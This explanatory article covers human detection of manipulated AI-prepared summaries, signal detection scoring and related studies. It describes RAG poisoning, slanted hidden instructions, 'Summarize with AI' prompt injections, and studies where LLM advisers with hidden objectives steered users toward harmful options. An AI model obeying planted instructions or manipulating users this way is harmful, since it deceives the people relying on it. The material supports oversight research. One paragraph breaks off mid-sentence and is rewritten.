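# Why people often miss manipulated information even after being told about it, and what this means for human oversight of AI-assisted decisions

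## What does it mean to tell people that information was manipulated?

Disclosing manipulation means telling people that someone tampered, or may have tampered, with information they have relied on or are about to judge. Psychologists and computer scientists study whether people can then tell if anything was wrong, whether they can identify the altered part, and whether they change decisions based on it. This matters more in practice now that AI systems prepare many decisions that a person must approve.

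Suppose a purchasing manager at a bicycle maker has to choose Alder, Birch or Cedar to supply brake cables. The bids, delivery logs and inspection reports run to hundreds of pages, so the manager asks a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, for a one-page summary. The summary ranks Birch first. The manager finds it sensible and picks Birch. A week later, the IT department writes that someone may have tampered with the summary. The manager now has to work out whether anyone did, which part they changed, and whether Birch should keep the contract.

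### Where manipulation can enter

In a case like this, the model makes the material short enough to act on by selecting what looks relevant, restating it and perhaps ranking the options. The manager makes the decision without reading the bids, so the decision rests almost entirely on the summary.

A model will have learned little or nothing in training about Birch's deliveries last year. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which combines what a model learned in training with an outside collection of text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the method. When the manager types a question, a search component looks through the collection, here the company's files and perhaps some web pages, and returns the passages that seem relevant to the three suppliers. The software gives the model these passages, the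 question and a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions (such as "compare suppliers on price, quality and delivery"). The model writes its answer from all of this. RAG lets an organisation change the information the system uses without retraining the model, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) points out in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, but a false document can change that information just as easily.

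Someone can manipulate a model's answer by interfering with its sources or its instructions. In the first case, somebody plants or edits a document in the collection, and the model summarises it faithfully. In the second, the documents are unchanged, but the model is instructed to make Birch look good. The two can overlap because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so text inside a document can end up working as an instruction. NIST lists wrong summaries, suppressed sources and recommendations of fraudulent products among the possible results. *The Illusion of Choice* (Choi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used both routes at once, with poisoned sources and instructions to reframe the evidence.

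Microsoft (2026) reported that ordinary businesses already try this. They hid instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages so that a visitor's AI assistant would remember the company as a trusted source and favour it later. Microsoft's researchers found 50 such attempts by 31 companies in 60 days of links from email traffic. How well the attempts worked varied between assistants and over time. In the report's hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks one of these buttons, forgets about it, and much later signs a multi-year contract on the assistant's slanted advice.

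### Four kinds of manipulation

What the manager could find depends on what the tampering left behind. The table gives four versions of the supplier case, each with a different kind of tampering.

| Kind | In the true records | In the summary | Trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabrication | Nobody audited Birch | "An independent audit gave Birch top marks" | A claim with no original behind it |
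| Alteration | Birch delivered 88% of orders on time | Birch delivered 98% of orders on time | Two versions that disagree |
| Omission | Birch recalled a batch of cables last spring | Nothing about a recall | A gap |
| Slanted framing | Late deliveries fell from 24% to 12% at Birch and stayed at 4% at Alder | "Birch halved its late deliveries; Alder made no progress" | No false statement, only a lopsided choice of true ones |

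Other fields classify manipulation differently. The US Public Health Service regulation on research misconduct defines fabrication as making up data or results, and counts both changing and omitting data as falsification. Grouping these two makes sense in a rule about blame, but separating them helps someone trying to find the tampering, because looking for changed data is very different from looking for omitted data.

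An altered figure is easy to catch with the original at hand. Comparing the summary with the delivery log reveals the mismatch in seconds, but without the log, 98% looks no more suspicious than 88%. Fabrication is harder to establish because the manager has to search for an audit and fail to find it. A failed search is weaker evidence than a contradiction, since the audit might be in another folder. An omission leaves nothing on the page to check. Every summary leaves out nearly everything, so the manager would need some independent way of knowing what belongs there, such as a habit of asking about recalls for every supplier.

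Even a careful fact-check does not catch slanted framing, because the individual statements are true. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines "paltering" as the active use of truthful statements to mislead, and distinguishes it from stating falsehoods and from passively leaving out relevant things. It is true that Birch halved its late deliveries and Alder made no progress, but Alder had only a third as many late deliveries as Birch. To learn this, a reader would have to think of asking how many late deliveries each had, as well as how the numbers changed.

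Communication research makes a similar division. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful (quality), give enough information (quantity), keep to what is relevant (relation) and be clear (manner). As *Deception, trust, and credibility* recounts, McCornack's 1992 information manipulation theory counts breaching any of these expectations in order to mislead as deception. Under this theory, the invented audit and the 98% are breaches of quality, and the missing recall is a breach of quantity. The sentence about halved late deliveries is truthful, but misleads mainly by making progress look more relevant than performance.

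Two complications apply to all four kinds. First, the comparison that will expose the tampering depends on where the tampering happened. If the instructions made the model write 98%, the manager can open the cited delivery report and find 88%. If somebody edited the report itself, the manager will find 98% there too and be reassured. Only a record that the tamperer could not reach, such as the bicycle maker's own log of goods received, would reveal the change.

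The other is that an unintended error can look the same as manipulation. Language models sometimes get a figure wrong or invent a source without anyone interfering. Manipulation implies that someone meant to mislead, and a single wrong number isn't enough to show that. Several errors that all favour Birch would be better evidence, though not proof.

### Kinds of disclosure

The IT department's message was a post-disclosure notice because it came after the manager had read the summary. Sent beforehand, it would have been a forewarning, and the manager could have read the summary alongside the bids and put off forming a view. A manager who is told afterwards has to reconsider a judgement already made, partly from memory and perhaps after signing a contract.

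Notices also differ in how specific they are. "Someone may have tampered with this summary" is a general disclosure. "Someone raised Birch's on-time rate from 88% to 98%" is a specific one because it identifies what changed and how. General disclosures vary in strength: readers who are told that someone did tamper with the summary, rather than that someone may have, know that it was changed but not where.

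Most people who use chatbots meet something close to a general forewarning every day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026)

(The paragraph just above broke off with a repeated title. It should read as follows.)

Most people who use chatbots see something close to a general forewarning every day. Providers state that the system can make mistakes and recommend checking important information, which, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* observes, leaves much of the oversight to users. These notices concern error more than manipulation, but like general forewarnings, they apply equally to every answer, so they don't show users which ones to check.

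A disclosure can also give specifics about the motive but not about the text. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that flags manipulative tactics while people chat with an AI adviser. After seven to ten turns, they rate the advice. The researchers then reveal the adviser's hidden incentive, and people rate the same advice again for accuracy, balance, bias and helpfulness, and state whether they plan to act on it. For the purchasing manager, the equivalent would be learning that whoever set up the tool earns a commission from Birch. The manager would then know which way the summary probably leans, but not which sentences are slanted.

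### Detection, localisation and correction

The manager's three jobs are detection, which is judging that someone manipulated the information; localisation, which is identifying the manipulated part; and correction, which is changing the decision that relied on it. A post-disclosure guess is a person's answer, after the notice, about whether manipulation occurred or which item it affected. These guesses need careful scoring, because a person who calls everything manipulated will never miss a case.

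The more specific the notice, the less work remains for the manager. A manager who is told that someone may have tampered with the information still has to work out whether anyone did (detection), find what was changed (localisation), and make the decision. If the manager is told that someone did tamper with it, localisation and the decision remain. If the notice also identifies what was changed, only the decision remains.

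People can notice that information has been manipulated and still misidentify which part is false. Suppose that in this version of the example, the on-time rate is false and the audit is real. The manager correctly senses that the summary is too kind to Birch but wrongly blames the glowing audit. After checking the audit and finding that it is genuine, the manager may well drop the suspicion altogether.

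The manager might also find the false rate and stay with Birch anyway, because the impression of a dependable firm has stuck or because cancelling would cost too much. If Birch is much cheaper, it may be the best choice even at 88%. We can call the unchanged decision a failure only if we know which supplier was best on the true evidence. One advantage of an artificial task, such as the one Choi and colleagues built, is that the right answer is known.

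People can even correct for manipulation without detecting it. If a colleague routinely scores the original bids without seeing the summary, and the company chooses Alder as a result, the tampering does no harm, although nobody has noticed it.

### What the reviewer is there to add

The manager's position is common. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* uses the term for AI systems that include human feedback or intervention as part of their operation. In the narrower case of human-in-the-loop oversight, a person reviews what the system proposes and can reject it before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the human in the loop to a gate, because the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. They argue that a gate alone is not oversight, since someone who approves everything without judging it is still in the loop but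 reduces no risk. They would reserve "oversight" for a corrective role outside the decision process, though they accept that one person may hold both roles, with some tension between them.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several roles for a human overseer, including correcting errors and bias, providing justification and being accountable. The manager can be accountable for choosing Birch without having noticed anything wrong with the summary, but the corrective roles demand more. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) explicitly includes spotting malicious manipulation in the overseer's work, which it describes as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. For monitoring to succeed, the overseer must have access to the relevant cue, notice it and interpret it correctly. In the supplier case, the cue might be the 88%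 in the company's own log, which doesn't help if the manager can't access the log or mistakes the difference for a rounding problem.

The most demanding standard that Gaube and colleagues set out is that the overseer steps in on bad outputs and relies on good ones, so that person and system together do better than either alone. A manager who rejects every summary after one warning falls short of this standard by losing the benefit of the summaries that weren't manipulated.

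Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. The purchasing manager can refuse to sign, is paying attention and wants the best cables for the money. Tampering with the summary changes none of this, but it takes away the knowledge that the manager relies on the summary to provide. Baum and Laux hold that effective overseers must be able to assess the matter at least partly independently of the system under review. A manager who knows the three suppliers only from the summary has very little of that ability, and a general notice from the IT department does not provide it.

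## How is a guess about manipulation measured?

Suppose researchers turn the supplier case into an experiment. Two hundred people each read a one-page summary and choose a supplier. A random half get an accurate summary, and the other half get one slanted towards Birch. Everyone then receives the IT department's message and answers a question about tampering. The share of people who seem to detect the tampering will depend heavily on how that question is worded.

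### Six ways to ask

The table orders the questions by how much information they give participants, from least to most. The last column shows the result expected from people who can't tell the difference at all.

| Format | Example | Result without any ability to tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open question | "Did you notice anything unusual?" | Equal shares of "yes" in both groups, at no fixed level |
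| Stepwise interview | Broad questions, then "Did you suspect that someone had changed the summary?" | The same, at every step |
| Guess about one's own condition | "Was your summary manipulated?" | Equal shares of "yes"; 50% correct if the groups are the same size |
| Verdict on each item | "Genuine or altered?" for each of 20 statements | Equal shares of "altered" for both kinds; 50% correct if half are altered |
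| Choice of one item | "Which of these four statements is altered?" | 25% correct |
| Marking the altered part | "Underline what someone changed" | Depends on where people tend to mark |

The open question is standard in research on inattentional blindness, in which people busy with one task overlook something in plain view. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) shows why a "no" is hard to interpret. Participants judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial a red line appeared off to one side. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told participants about the line and asked which side it had been on. Of those who had reported noticing nothing, 63.6% picked the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Some of them must have taken in more than they reported.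 They may have doubted that what they saw counted as unusual, or worried about seeming inattentive to the main task. A reader who found one sentence about Birch slightly odd could answer "no" for the same reasons.

Stepwise interviews start broad and become more specific. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) used one with 32 people who had chosen the more attractive of two faces in a series of pairs. On five trials, the computer showed them the face they had rejected as if they had picked it, and asked them to explain the choice. Twelve people (37.5%) objected at least once while explaining. Another 12 mentioned the swaps when a questionnaire asked about problems with the task, bringing the total to 75%. The researchers then described two groups, one with swapped faces and one without, and 26 people (81.3%) placed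 themselves in the group with swaps.

All 32 belonged to that group, so nobody knows how many people would have given the same answer without any swaps. Taya and colleagues accept that some of the later "detections" may be guesses or confabulations. They based their analysis on the first figure, for which they had a baseline, since nobody objected when the computer showed the right face.

In the last step of that interview, participants guessed which condition they were in. If the groups are equal in size, people who can't tell will be right half the time on average, however inclined they are to answer "manipulated". This doesn't hold for unequal groups. If three quarters of the participants get a slanted summary, someone who would answer "manipulated" regardless has a 75% chance of being right. Judgments of individual items have the same weakness, since someone who calls all 100 statements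 in a file genuine will be 90% correct if ten are false. But each person judges many items, so researchers can score individuals as well as groups.

Asking people to choose one item from several tells them that something is wrong, so it tests only whether they can find it. The chance of guessing correctly is one divided by the number of items. When people mark a region themselves, chance is harder to work out because guesses aren't spread evenly. *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (2017) divided photos into 12 regions, so evenly spread guesses would be right about 8% of the time. The researchers had also asked people to pick a region in untouched photos, and they counted how often those picks landed where the alteration was in the doctored version. This happened 23% of the time overall, ranging from 9% to 53% between types of manipulation. Readers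 of a supplier summary would probably underline mostly figures and superlatives, so the marks they make on an unaltered copy are the right baseline there too.

### Separating discrimination from suspicion

Scoring yes/no guesses requires two rates. The hit rate H is the share of people with a manipulated summary who say "manipulated". The false-positive rate F is the share of people with a clean summary who say "manipulated".

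H = hits ÷ all manipulated cases

F = false positives ÷ all unmanipulated cases

Balanced accuracy = ½ [H + (1 − F)]

Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two kinds of case, so it stays at 50% for guessers even if the groups differ in size. It doesn't show how suspicious people were. For that, researchers use signal detection theory, which models a judgement as evidence plus a threshold. Each summary leaves the reader with some amount of evidence of tampering. The amounts vary, and the theory assumes that they form one bell curve for clean summaries and another, further to the right, for manipulated ones. A reader says "manipulated" when the evidence passes a personal threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

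d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is about 0.52 and z(30%) is about −0.52. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two curves. The response criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between them. It is positive when people hesitate to say "manipulated" and negative when they say it readily.

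Now suppose that 70 of the 100 people with the slanted summary say "manipulated". That sounds like a good result. If 70 of the 100 people with the accurate summary also say it, d′ is 0.52 − 0.52 = 0, and balanced accuracy is 50%. The participants had become suspicious (c = −0.52), but the suspicion had no connection with what they had read. The same 70% could also come from people who discriminate well, or from people who have it backwards:

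| Hit rate | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 5% | 82.5% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 0 | −0.52 |
| 70% | 85% | 42.5% | −0.51 | −0.78 |

A study without an unmanipulated control group provides only the first column, so readers can't tell which row applies to the study, however large its sample is.

Choi and colleagues report both rates for their AI adviser. After disclosure, 60% of the people in the manipulated condition recognised the manipulation, and the false-positive rate was 30%. These rates give a d′ of about 0.78 and a criterion close to neutral (c = 0.14). People could detect the manipulation to some extent, but less well than a reader might think if they compared the 60% with zero instead of with the false-positive rate.

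Each participant in such a study usually answers only once, because they are no longer naive after that, so d′ is calculated for the group rather than for each person. Nartker and colleagues call this pooled respondent a "super subject" and discuss the assumptions behind it. If people differ in their thresholds, pooled yes/no answers tend to understate d′. The calculation also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, but this made little difference in their data. When they let the widths differ by a quarter, a d′ of 2.01 became 1.90 or 2.12. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% make z infinite, so they applied the usual correction of adding 0.5 to each of the four counts.

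Precision, the chance that a "manipulated" verdict is right, depends on how common manipulation is as well as on d′ and c.

### Why two items are easier than one

Suppose that a reader gets two summaries side by side, one clean and one manipulated, and has to say which is manipulated. The reader can pick whichever looks worse, and no longer needs a threshold. Signal detection theory predicts this accuracy:

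Share correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below x. For a reader with a d′ of 1, the predicted accuracy is Φ(0.71), or 76%. If the same reader gives yes/no verdicts on single summaries with a neutral threshold, the predicted accuracy is Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.5), or 69%. Any lean towards "yes" or "no" lowers balanced accuracy below 69%.

The difference arises because a paired choice leaves more room for error than a yes/no verdict. In a yes/no verdict, the best threshold lies midway between the curves, half a standard deviation from the average of each. In a paired choice, the reader compares the evidence in the two summaries directly, and the average gap is a full standard deviation. Chance variation in both summaries now matters, but it partly cancels, so the spread of the gap is √2, or about 1.41, rather than 2. The room for error is therefore 1/1.41,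 or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for the yes/no verdict.

A score of 76% in a paired task and 69% in a yes/no task can reflect the same ability. One study of radiographs used both formats, and percentages from the two are comparable only after conversion to d′. The purchasing manager has the harder task, with only one summary and no unmanipulated version to compare it with.

### What clinical trials do with "don't know"

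Medical researchers have a similar problem. Patients in a blinded trial aren't supposed to know whether they are getting the real treatment or an imitation, because knowing could affect the results. To check, researchers ask them to guess which they received, usually with "don't know" as an option. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (2024) notes that most trials don't measure the quality of blinding. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares the available scores for trials that do.

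Bang's index, from 2004, gives each group its own score: the share who guess correctly minus the share who guess wrongly. People who answer "don't know" count in the total but on neither side. The index runs from −1 (everyone is wrong) to +1 (everyone is right), and 0 means that right and wrong guesses balance. Here it is for an invented study of summaries with 50 people in each group:

| Group | "Manipulated" | "Not manipulated" | "Don't know" | Bang's index |
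| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manipulated summary | 30 | 10 | 10 | (30 − 10) ÷ 50 = 0.40 |
| Clean summary | 25 | 15 | 10 | (15 − 25) ÷ 50 = −0.20 |

Much of the apparent detection behind the 0.40 is a general readiness to say "manipulated". People with the clean summary also leaned towards that answer, which was wrong for them, and so scored −0.20. The sum of the two scores, 0.20, measures how far the groups' answers differ. If nobody answered "don't know", the sum would be exactly 2(H − F).

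Muñoz Laguna and colleagues re-analyse a more extreme case, an acupuncture trial in which nearly all patients guessed that their treatment was real. All 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed this, for a Bang's index of 1, as did 19 of the 21 who received sham acupuncture, for an index of −0.81. The first index alone would look like a complete failure of blinding. Trial researchers call it wishful thinking when both groups guess that their treatment is real, as *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network* (2026) explains for sham chiropractic treatment. The equivalent after a warning about tampering would be general suspicion.

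The older index, which James and colleagues proposed in 1996, gives one score for the whole trial. It runs from 0, when everyone guesses correctly, to 1, and random guessing without any "don't know" answers gives 0.5. "Don't know" answers strongly affect the score because each one counts fully as a sign of successful blinding. For the invented study above, the index is 0.55. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues also give a hypothetical trial in which 85 of 100 people in each group answer "don't know" and the other 15 all guess correctly. James's index is still 0.85, which counts as successful blinding.

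Their real examples include a 2023 trial in which cardiologists guessed whether AI or a human sonographer had made the initial reading of a scan. About 43% of the answers were "don't know". When the cardiologists guessed, they said "AI" for 57% of the AI readings and 42% of the human ones. James's index is 0.68, which usually counts as good blinding, while the guesses alone give a d′ of about 0.36. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the cardiologists often felt unable to tell but did slightly better than chance when they guessed.

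The main thing for studies of manipulation to borrow is the "don't know" option, together with a score for each group. A plain yes/no question doesn't distinguish a reader who is confident that the summary hasn't been manipulated from one who has no idea, and the two need different help. But people who answer "don't know" can still have weak knowledge, as shown by the people who located a line they hadn't noticed, so it makes sense to then ask them for a best guess.

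### What else can produce a "yes" or a "no"

People in experiments try to work out what the experiment is about. In *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, the psychiatrist Martin Orne (1969) used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that tell participants what the researcher expects or hopes to find. These cues include rumours, the setting, the instructions and the procedure. Orne argued that participants mostly want to be useful and to look good, and that they adjust their answers accordingly, often without being clearly aware of it. A message about tampering is an unusually strong cue, because participants may assume that nobody would send it if nothing had happened.

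Some evidence suggests that this worry is exaggerated. In the two experiments of *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, researchers told some participants that they had used deception, then asked about suspicion. The admission didn't increase the suspicion that people reported, and what they said they had suspected didn't follow the content of the admission. This is reassuring about questions like "Were you suspicious at the time?" but less so about "Do you now think that someone manipulated your summary?", because a sensible person answering the second question will treat the notice itself as evidence.

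A control group that gets the same notice solves most of this problem, because the notice then pushes both groups towards "yes". Orne also proposed a simpler check, the "non-experiment", in which people hear the procedure described and answer as if they had been through it. If 70% of people who have never seen a summary say "manipulated" after reading the notice, the notice alone can produce that figure. Orne warned that this shows only that the notice could have led participants to their answer, not that it did.

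Participants also hide what they know. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" between a participant who fears disqualification for having seen through the study and a researcher who doesn't want to lose the data. Even when an accomplice has told participants about the deception in advance, many don't admit afterwards that they knew.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether 64 people doing a task like the one with swapped faces noticed swaps without reporting them. After explaining the trick, they asked participants to pick out the manipulated trials and, if they had noticed swaps without mentioning them, to say why. The questionnaire offered reasons such as having pressed the wrong key, taking the swap for part of the experiment, or not caring. Participants had often noticed swaps that they didn't report. Their pupils also widened on manipulated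 trials, whether or not they reported a swap. This response occurred at the time of the swap, so the later explanation couldn't have influenced it. But a person whose pupils widen hasn't necessarily judged that something is wrong, and could still sign a contract with Birch.

Participants can also make the opposite error and report suspicion they never had, because someone who has just learned of a deception may prefer to have seen it coming. This is one reason to distrust suspicion probes, the questions psychologists ask after an experiment to find out who saw through it. *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that nobody has systematically validated them. In a review of 1,130 studies in a leading journal, 75% involved some deception, but only 12% reported a probe. The psychologist David Chester would use probes only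 in pilot studies until someone validates them, partly because asking about suspicion may change how people remember the study.

The timing of the measurement matters for a similar reason. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports 238 manipulations of people's earlier decisions. Participants detected 18.9% of them on the spot and another 36.6% only in retrospect. A study that counted only the immediate detections would reach a very different conclusion about the same people than one that counted both. Orne pointed out that a participant may catch on during the interview itself and then sincerely describe an awareness that had no effect on their earlier behavior. But people also forget, so a late question can miss things they did notice.

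Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out four criteria for measures of awareness, two of which deal with timing and memory. Immediacy means asking during the behaviour, if that doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards. Sensitivity means asking under the best conditions for recall, with the same cues that people had when they acted. Asking a manager a week later, without the summary, meets neither criterion. If the manager says "I don't think so", the answer may reflect their memory more than their ability to spot a slanted sentence.

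Newell and Shanks's relevance criterion is that researchers should ask only about information that bears on the behaviour. They illustrate it with an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings, tended to take the one on the far right, and denied that position had influenced them. Newell and Shanks argue that the denial may have been correct. If people go from left to right and prefer each new pair when it seems no worse than the last, they will end up choosing the one on the far right, but their reason will be quality. In the supplier study, if a researcher asked whether someone had given the model hidden instructions, a reader could answer "no" and still have noticed what mattered for the decision, which is that the passage about late deliveries seemed lopsided.

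The remaining criterion is reliability, which means that nothing irrelevant to the behaviour, such as a wish to please, should affect the answer. The measure should also be consistent. *Regressive research* (2017) examines a dataset in which people's scores on two tests of awareness correlated at only 0.37. When a measure is that noisy, a group of people who "didn't notice" will include some who did. Researchers who find that the manipulation affected this group differently can easily misread the result.

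A bad outcome can also prompt the guess, and a control group doesn't correct for this. Suppose participants learn, before they answer, that Birch's cables failed. People with the slanted summary chose Birch more often, so more of them get bad news and conclude that something was wrong with the summary. H rises above F although nobody has noticed anything in the text. Patients whose pain eases may likewise infer that they are getting the real treatment. *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* (2026) describes a trial that asked patients in weeks 3 and 7 to guess which treatment they were getting and to give their reason. The reason helps to separate patients who recognised the device from those who only felt better.

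### What a sound measure needs

For the supplier study, researchers would randomly assign people to clean or slanted summaries and send everyone the same notice, worded to be true for both groups. They would question people right after the choice, before anyone learns how the suppliers performed, and keep the summary on the screen. The interviewer or computer program asking the questions would have no information about who got which version, and would first tell people that they will be paid whatever they answer.

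The order of the questions matters because participants could learn something about the manipulation from each one. They would first say whether they had suspected anything while reading, and then whether they now think someone manipulated their summary. They could answer "don't know", but would then be asked for a best guess. Next, they would rate their confidence and give a reason. After that, everyone, including those with a clean copy, would mark the sentence they think is most likely to have been altered. The marks on clean copies give the chance level. Finally, participants could change their choice of supplier, which would measure correction separately.

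The published results would include all the counts for both groups, so that others can compute whichever score they prefer. They would also indicate the uncertainty. Even with 100 people in each group, a hit rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 30% give a 95% confidence interval for d′ of roughly 0.4 to 1.1, from barely useful discrimination to fairly good.

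## What happened when users of manipulated AI advisers were told or asked?

Choi and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the supplier case. They had people make decisions with a manipulated RAG system, disclosed the manipulation, and then tested whether people recognised it. In two other experiments with manipulated advisers, the researchers didn't ask participants to guess, but judged from their ratings and free comments whether they had noticed. The percentages from these studies differ a lot, partly because the researchers asked very different questions.

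### A manipulated adviser, followed by disclosure

In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, participants made decisions in an invented environment using either a neutral RAG system or one that combined poisoned sources with slanted instructions. In the supplier case, the equivalent manipulation would be to put a forged audit of Birch in the company's files and also tell the model to emphasize Birch's progress.

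People in an invented environment have no prior knowledge of it to draw on, whereas an experienced buyer may remember a late delivery from Birch. Detecting manipulation is therefore probably harder for them than for that buyer, but no harder than for a manager who knows the suppliers only from the summary.

The researchers gave the same task to AI agents, which are programs that consult the system and make the decision on a user's behalf.

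| | People | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest fall in decision accuracy | 50 percentage points | 28 percentage points |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 48% |
| Corrected the initial decision after new evidence | 40% | 93% |

The 50-point drop is large, but it comes from the comparison with the largest effect, so the average may be smaller. If 80% of people in that comparison chose correctly with the neutral system, only 30% would have done so with the manipulated one.

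The 60% hit rate after disclosure and the 30% false-positive rate give a balanced accuracy of 65%. (Like the d′ of 0.78, this figure is calculated from the published rates, not reported by the researchers.) If ten purchasing managers had a manipulated summary and ten had a clean one, six of the first ten would recognise the manipulation and three of the other ten would wrongly suspect it. That makes 13 correct answers out of 20, compared with an average of ten from flipping a coin.

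The calculation assumes that 30% of the people who used the neutral system wrongly gave a "manipulated" verdict, which is what "false-positive rate" normally means. Some writers use the term for the share of "manipulated" verdicts that are wrong. Under that definition, with groups of equal size, the rate among users of the neutral system would be about 26% and d′ would be 0.9, so little would change.

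The number of participants matters more, and the abstract gives percentages without group sizes. With 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for d′ would run from just below zero to about 1.6, so participants could have been guessing. With 50 in each group, it would run from about 0.3 to 1.3.

Choi and colleagues presented their work at a workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference, and call it an initial study. It can show that a manipulated RAG system can lead many people to wrong decisions, and that some of them don't recognise the manipulation even after disclosure. The study doesn't establish 60% as a general detection rate, because a clumsier forgery or a more specific notice would presumably raise the figure.

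Researchers can run much larger experiments on related questions. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) involved more than 10,000 people in the US, the UK and India, whose decisions about public policy, finance and health had real stakes. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how susceptible 303 people were to deception by AI agents that an attacker had compromised.

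There were also false positives, with three in ten people distrusting a system that was working normally. Learning about one manipulative adviser may make people warier of others. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people trusted AI in general less after the debriefing than before the study, whether or not the interface had warned them during the chat.

### Recognising manipulation and correcting the decision

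Sixty percent of people recognised the manipulation and 40% corrected their decision. The share who recognised it but didn't act on it could be more than 20%, because some of those who corrected their decision may have been convinced by the new evidence without recognising the manipulation.

The two percentages may also be shares of different groups. The 40% could cover only people who chose wrongly at first, since the others had nothing to correct. In that case, most wrong decisions stayed wrong after the new evidence. But the 40% could also cover everyone in the manipulated condition. If 70% of them had chosen wrongly at first, 40% of everyone would be 57% of those who chose wrongly, and most wrong decisions would have been corrected.

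Under either interpretation, these people had more help than the manager in the supplier case, because they received new evidence. The IT department's message only gives the manager a reason to look for some.

### Would an AI agent do better?

The agents lost less accuracy than people did and corrected far more of their decisions, which is a reason to delegate to them. Choi and colleagues nevertheless consider them less reliable at detecting manipulation because they had a higher false-positive rate. That rate alone doesn't show they were less reliable, since an agent that raises more false alarms may also catch more real cases. With a false-positive rate of 48%, an agent would need a hit rate of about 77% to match people's d′. If the agents' hit rate was higher than that, they discriminated better than people and had more false alarms because they were more inclined to say "manipulated".

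The 93% also has more than one possible explanation. An agent may correct its decision because it weighs the new evidence well, or because it tends to follow whatever it read last. Both produce good results when the new evidence is true, but an agent that follows whatever it read last could be misled again, since an attacker who can plant one document can probably plant a second. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give agents a correct decision, then show them misleading evidence and count how many abandon the correct decision.

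Other experiments have found agents easier to influence than people. The MIT Media Lab had agents choose between products presented with persuasive cues such as expert endorsements, claims of popularity and warnings of scarcity. The cues shifted the agents' choices even when the products were otherwise identical, and the agents were far more susceptible than humans. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, Cherep (2026) tested leading language models with defaults, suggestions and highlighted information, and also compared their behaviour with that of humans.

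These findings may be compatible with those of Choi and colleagues. If two products are identical, only the cue separates them, so an agent that uses every piece of text will follow it. In a decision with a right answer, an agent can weigh the cue against other evidence, which it may read more thoroughly than a person would. This explanation is a guess, but the difference in results is a good reason not to assume that replacing the manager with an agent would make the company safer.

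### Advisers with a hidden objective

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did not warn their 233 participants about manipulation or ask them about it directly. The participants discussed everyday decisions with an adviser that ran on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. About half considered purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop), and the rest considered emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work).

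Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping scenarios, one harmful option was a nonexistent product with attractive terms and few or no reviews. Another had more features than the user needed and was over budget. The third was cheap at first but came with fees that eventually exceeded the budget. Participants rated all four options on a ten-point scale before and after talking with the adviser for at least ten turns.

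There were three versions of the adviser. The neutral one had instructions to act in the user's interest. The second had a hidden objective, expressed as points: 100 for steering the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. The third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as creating false urgency or making the user feel guilty. All three had access to the user's personality traits from a questionnaire.

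| Decision and adviser | People | Shifts towards a harmful option | Found the adviser helpful | Remarked on signs of influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase, neutral | 40 | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Purchase, hidden objective | 38 | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Purchase, hidden objective and tactics | 38 | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional, neutral | 39 | 12.8% | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| Emotional, hidden objective | 37 | 42.3% | 86.5% | 8.1% |
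| Emotional, hidden objective and tactics | 41 | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.8% |

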